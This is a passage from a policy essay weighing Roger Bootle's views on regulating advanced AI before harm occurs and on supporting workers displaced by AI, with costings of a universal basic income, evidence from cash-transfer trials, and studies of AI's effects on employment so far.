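The main problem with a harm-by-harm approach is that it usually acts after somebody has been hurt. That is tolerable with cars, because the insurer can compensate the cyclist and the software maker can fix the fault. It would be useless after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI. The journalist Sam Leith argued in *The Spectator* that a technology able to "break things irreparably" needs close regulation. He pointed out that governments already strictly regulate risky virus research and monitor who can get the ingredients for explosives.

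Economists have a version of this argument that doesn't depend on dread. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School showed in 1984 that liability works badly when companies can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Imagine an AI company worth £10 billion whose model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £1 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth £500 million a year to society, so the company should buy it if it costs £100 million. But the company can't lose more than the £10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only £10 million a year. The safeguard would save it £5 million a year, so liability alone gives it no reason to buy.

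This is the kind of market failure that Bootle's test should catch, and the remedy has to come before the harm. Proposals from 2026 would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for the companies that build the most capable models. A stricter rule could make those companies wait, say, three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. California already has a milder law than those proposals. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators, but it does not require outside testing.

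These measures would fare differently under Bootle's test. A check on whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus targets a specific harm. A compulsory wait is closer to restraining the technology, because it delays a model even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

A single delay need not cost much, however. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, getting those gains three months late leaves output about 0.125 percent lower than it would have been, or just under £4 billion a year in an economy of £3 trillion. Repeated delays would add up, but a single one is worth the cost if it prevents even a small chance of disaster.

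### The light-touch reply

Opponents of early regulation reply that officials are bad at guessing which harms will occur. Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, argued that innovation should go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. The former Conservative minister John Redwood, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, thinks existing law is enough, because a person who sets up a computer to commit fraud has still committed fraud.

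Redwood's argument works for deliberate crimes. It is much weaker when a system does something that nobody intended, since fraud requires dishonesty and the person who set up the computer may have been perfectly honest. (He also counts libel as a crime, but England and Wales abolished criminal libel in 2010 and now leave it to the civil courts.)

A more practical worry is that regulation turns into paperwork. King's College London's *Regulation and innovation* (2026) describes how British regulators and departments put ever more effort into showing they have followed the proper process, which slows decisions and hurts growth. Handing a decision to an outsider can seem the safest course. Outside testing of AI could easily lead to the same problem, with companies paying for long reports that change nothing. Large companies can also afford such reports more easily than small ones.

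National rules may also fail to reach important AI systems developed abroad. The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (June 2026) concludes that AI is definitely dangerous and that governments should certainly try to regulate it, but will probably fail. It favours a kind of disarmament pact between the United States and China. In *The Economic Outlook* (2023), a set of slides for actuaries, Bootle saw the world dividing into blocs led by those two countries, with "duplicated technologies". He was describing trade, but if he is right, a British or American rule will not bind a Chinese developer.

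These objections count more heavily against blocking and delay than against testing. Thierer and colleagues would allow the state to act once someone has made a compelling case. When a harm is irreversible, that case is useful only if it is made before the harm occurs, and a good test can supply the evidence for it. A test can also show that a feared danger does not exist, which should appeal to anyone who shares Bootle's worry about a heavy-handed state.

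## What should government do for people who lose work to AI?

Bootle would help people who lose work to AI through better education and modest changes to existing policy. He rejects a universal basic income, and he would not tax or ban the machines that replace workers. These proposals fit his expectation that most displaced people will find other work, but he has conceded that the state would have to do far more if human pay collapsed.

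### Schools, and accepting some inequality

According to Aibrary's summary of *The AI Economy*, Bootle wants schools to do less rote learning and to encourage more creativity, critical thinking and lifelong learning. Bitely, another book-summary service, adds literature, art and ethics to the list. Neither summary is good evidence of his exact proposals, but both fit the forecast in his November 2023 slides that routine mental jobs will disappear and many new jobs will involve people and their relationships.

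School reform works slowly, however. A child who started school in 2026 won't look for a full-time job until about 2040, and reform comes too late for the 45-year-old clerk whose job Bootle expects to disappear.

Bootle thinks piecemeal changes to income support are probably a better response than a radical shift to a UBI, according to Martin Wolf's *Financial Times* review, quoted by World of Books. One Goodreads reader understood him to advise governments to wait until they clearly need to act. Another reproduces a getAbstract summary, which concludes that accepting inequality may be the best approach because relative poverty has been falling worldwide. That reason is doubtful in Britain, where relative poverty has fallen only a little since the mid-1990s.

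Aibrary suggests that AI could make lawyers and doctors cheaper, much as Uber made taxi rides cheaper, and so reduce some kinds of inequality. That will depend on who loses income. If law firms stop hiring trainees while the partners keep their fees, inequality gets worse.

### What a UBI would cost

In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, told the *Financial Times* that workers in industries that disappear would need "some sort of UBI" and a way to retrain. Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, adds that Stockwood had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it.

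Bootle was scornful of universal basic income (UBI) in his July 2019 article. He called it "once fanciful" and could hardly believe that Switzerland had held a referendum on it, in which almost a quarter of voters were in favour. Other people's accounts of the book attribute two objections to him. The Society of Professional Economists' reviewer says he worries that a UBI might reduce the incentive to work at any level. According to Aibrary, he also argues that a UBI people could live on would cost far too much, while an affordable one would be too small to solve the problem.

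Britain has about 55 million adults, so paying each of them £10,000 a year would cost £550 billion, around two-fifths of all public spending. Abolishing every existing benefit, including the state pension, would save roughly £330 billion. Adding 20p in the pound to every rate of income tax would raise about the remaining £220 billion, if nobody worked less as a result.

Even then, many people would be worse off. The full new state pension is about £12,500 a year, so a pensioner who relies on it would lose £2,500. Bourne (2018) asked in *A universal basic income could be a price worth paying* what £10,000 for every adult would do to employment. Elsewhere Bourne warned that a UBI of £200 a week, almost the same amount, would not protect every current claimant even with £100 billion of extra spending. Claimants with several children or high rents would be most at risk.

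An income of £10,000 would not replace a wage either. Someone who earns £40,000 takes home about £32,300, so after losing their job they would have less than a third of their previous take-home pay.

Supporters of a UBI reply that the £550 billion exaggerates the burden, because most workers would pay much of the money back in tax. With the extra 20p, the worker on £40,000 would receive £10,000 and pay about £5,500 more. That is a fair point about the net cost, but the higher tax rate would still affect every decision about whether to work more.

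### Would people stop working?

The effect on incentives to work is less clear than Bootle's objection suggests. A basic-rate taxpayer now keeps 72p of an extra pound of earnings, after income tax and National Insurance. With the extra 20p of tax they would keep 52p, so they would have less reason to work more. But someone on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, keeps only about 32p, because the government withdraws 55p of benefit for each pound of take-home pay. If a UBI replaced Universal Credit, that person would also keep 52p and would gain more from working. The £10,000 would still make it easier for both to work less.

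Three trials help show how large that last effect is. Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, ran one for the government. Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied a second trial, in the United States, that Sam Altman of OpenAI helped finance. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen ran the third in Germany with the research institute DIW Berlin.

| Trial | Payment | Comparison group | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
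| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month for two years to 2,000 unemployed people | Other unemployed people on benefits | About six more days of work in a year |
| United States, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people on low incomes | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | About 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month for three years to 122 people living alone | About 1,580 people who got no payment | No clear change, at around 40 hours a week |

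The American trial is the most relevant to Bootle's objection because it was large and gave people extra money. It supports him on the direction of the effect, but the effect was small. The Finnish payment mostly replaced unemployment benefit and continued after people found a job, so that trial tested the effect of not withdrawing a benefit. (Finland also tightened its benefit rules in 2018, which makes the six days hard to interpret.)

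All three trials probably understate what a permanent UBI would do. Few people give up a career for a payment that will stop in three years, and no participant paid a higher tax rate to fund the scheme.

Bootle's objection seems inconsistent with his view of leisure. The four-day week that he endorsed in the Speakers Associates podcast would cut a standard week by about seven and a half hours, more than five times the American reduction. His concern is reasonable as a matter of fairness, because taxpayers would fund the free time that a UBI makes possible, whereas people who choose a four-day week give up some of the pay they could have earned. But a reduction of an hour or so a week is no great threat to the economy.

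Free-market economists disagree about basic income. A Hoover Institution article argues that a large UBI would mean millions of people never work, depriving everyone else of what those people might have produced. But the Adam Smith Institute's *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment* backs a basic income, partly because nobody knows yet what form the disruption will take.

### Retraining and wage insurance

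If Bootle is right that there will be enough jobs, the main problem is getting people into them. Susskind (2026) explained in a February lecture that displaced workers may lack the right skills, live in the wrong place, or refuse work that conflicts with their sense of identity. He pointed out that the existence of jobs makes little difference to people in that position.

Retraining is the usual answer, but its record is mixed. A large American evaluation of federal programmes found little evidence that general training grants raised earnings. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) found much better results from programmes that select applicants carefully and train them for a particular local industry. Participants earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after they finished. But most of them were low-paid workers moving into better jobs, and a 50-year-old clerk who has lost a well-paid job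 may gain less.

AI also makes it harder to choose what to teach people who need to retrain. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* expects the first job losses in work that is done almost entirely on a computer and where some mistakes are tolerable, such as remote customer service. A course that retrains a customer service worker as a bookkeeper could be out of date before it ends.

Wage insurance avoids some of this difficulty because workers choose the new job. If someone who earned £40,000 takes a job at £28,000, the government might pay half of the £12,000 difference for two years. Benjamin Hyman and colleagues studied an American wage insurance scheme for older workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, and found that it got people back to work sooner and raised their long-run earnings. No publicly available source shows that Bootle has proposed wage insurance, but it is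 a piecemeal change and pays people only if they work.

### Chace's objection

All of this help depends on there being jobs to move into. Chace complained in 2019 that Bootle seemed determined from the outset to dismiss technological unemployment, and gave his supposedly decisive argument against it less than a quarter of the way through the book. Chace argued that nobody could rule out mass unemployment given how fast computing power was growing, though he didn't claim it was certain.

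Chace also disputed Bootle's claims about human dexterity, creativity and flexibility. He cited move 37, an unexpected and brilliant move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, as an example of AI creativity. He quoted Bootle's claim that he could not imagine an AI assessing the answers to an old Oxford question, "Was the Black Death a good thing?" Any leading chatbot can now answer it decently, weighing the death toll against the higher wages survivors earned because labour was scarce.

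They also disagreed about exponential growth. Bootle argued that it always levels off into an S-curve. Chace replied that everyone knows this, and that what matters is when it happens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluator METR (2026), gives the best current evidence. METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs to do it. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours and doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

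METR's results are hard to reconcile with Bootle's confidence in human flexibility, even though its tasks are largely software tasks and an employer needs more than a 50 percent success rate. In the 2023 slides he said language models were nowhere close to artificial general intelligence, and a jobs forecast that assumes they are still that far off now looks unreliable.

Bootle's claims about robots have held up better. In the same slides, he pointed out that the use of industrial robots was not growing exponentially. It still wasn't in 2024, when factories installed about 540,000 of them, roughly as many as in 2022. His examples have held up less well. In September 2024 Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying a shoelace, one of the tasks Bootle had said were beyond robots, though it did much worse when the shoe started out of place. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders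 for a $20,000 household robot, with human operators ready to take over remotely for chores it couldn't manage. Plumbers and carers therefore have longer than clerks before machines can do their work, though perhaps not decades.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Machines can be able to do a job for years before employers cut staff, and studies disagree about how AI has affected employment. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment* notes that unemployment has risen in many rich countries since the launch of ChatGPT, and cites the strongest evidence that AI is partly responsible, a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). Using American payroll records, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. This is what one would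 expect if AI can do a beginner's tasks but an experienced person still has to check the results.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records and ruled out all but very small average effects on pay or hours. Averages can hide a loss among beginners, though, and their data ended in 2024, before models could complete hour-long tasks.

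Curtice (2026), in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion*, described worrying rises in British youth unemployment, which may have causes other than AI. Rogelberg cites a Morgan Stanley report of 8 percent net job losses from AI in a year. That figure cannot apply to the whole country, since it would mean more than 2.5 million lost jobs.

Many economists still share Bootle's optimism. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) calls mass job destruction improbable, because AI would have to produce huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers rather than help them. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) says mass unemployment from AI would have no precedent. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) recalls a 1970s British television programme that predicted the microprocessor would eliminate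 millions of jobs. Bootle's forecast has held up so far, but the human advantages he based it on have shrunk a good deal.

### If pay did become "appallingly low"

A useful middle case is the "extreme" scenario from the AI company Anthropic, which Leam (2026) reports in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*. It combines growth of 15.4 percent a year with unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among workers who do mental tasks. In Britain, 12 percent would be about 4.3 million people. Paying each of them £25,000 a year would cost around £108 billion, a fifth of the cost of the £10,000 UBI, and would come much closer to replacing a wage. So Bootle's preference for targeted help still makes sense even if unemployment is fairly severe.

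Bootle's worry about incentives is more serious for payments that depend on being out of work, because someone who gets £25,000 while unemployed has no financial reason to take a job at £20,000. The government would have to withdraw the payment gradually or use wage insurance.

The case against a UBI is much weaker in the future that Bootle thinks will probably never come. If an hour of human work is worth only £1, the American trial's reduction in hours would cost the economy about £70 a year per person. A UBI would also be more affordable, because an economy growing at 15.4 percent a year doubles in under five years, so the £550 billion cost would fall from about 18 percent of British output to 9 percent. The government would have to raise the money mainly from the owners of capital. Bootle predicted in July 2019 that mass poverty would lead to much higher taxes on the better off, perhaps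 to fund a UBI, but he plainly disliked the prospect.

Money would not replace everything people get from a job, as the *Financial Times* column *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money* argues. *A brave new workless world*, in strategy+business, describes Susskind's proposal to tax capital to fund a basic income for people who contribute to society in some way. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work if it brings friendships or political stability, but suspect that in the long run society would do better to provide them in other ways.

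Bootle's advice to wait is sensible for a UBI, which would be expensive to introduce and hard to withdraw, but delaying preparation is riskier. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* warns that governments and central banks may react too slowly even if fears about AI are overdone. Britain did set up its furlough scheme within weeks in 2020, paying 80 percent of the wages of people who couldn't work. But furlough supported workers whose jobs still existed and who mostly expected to return to them, and the government could pay them through their employers' payrolls, which wouldn't reach a 22-year-old who has never been hired.
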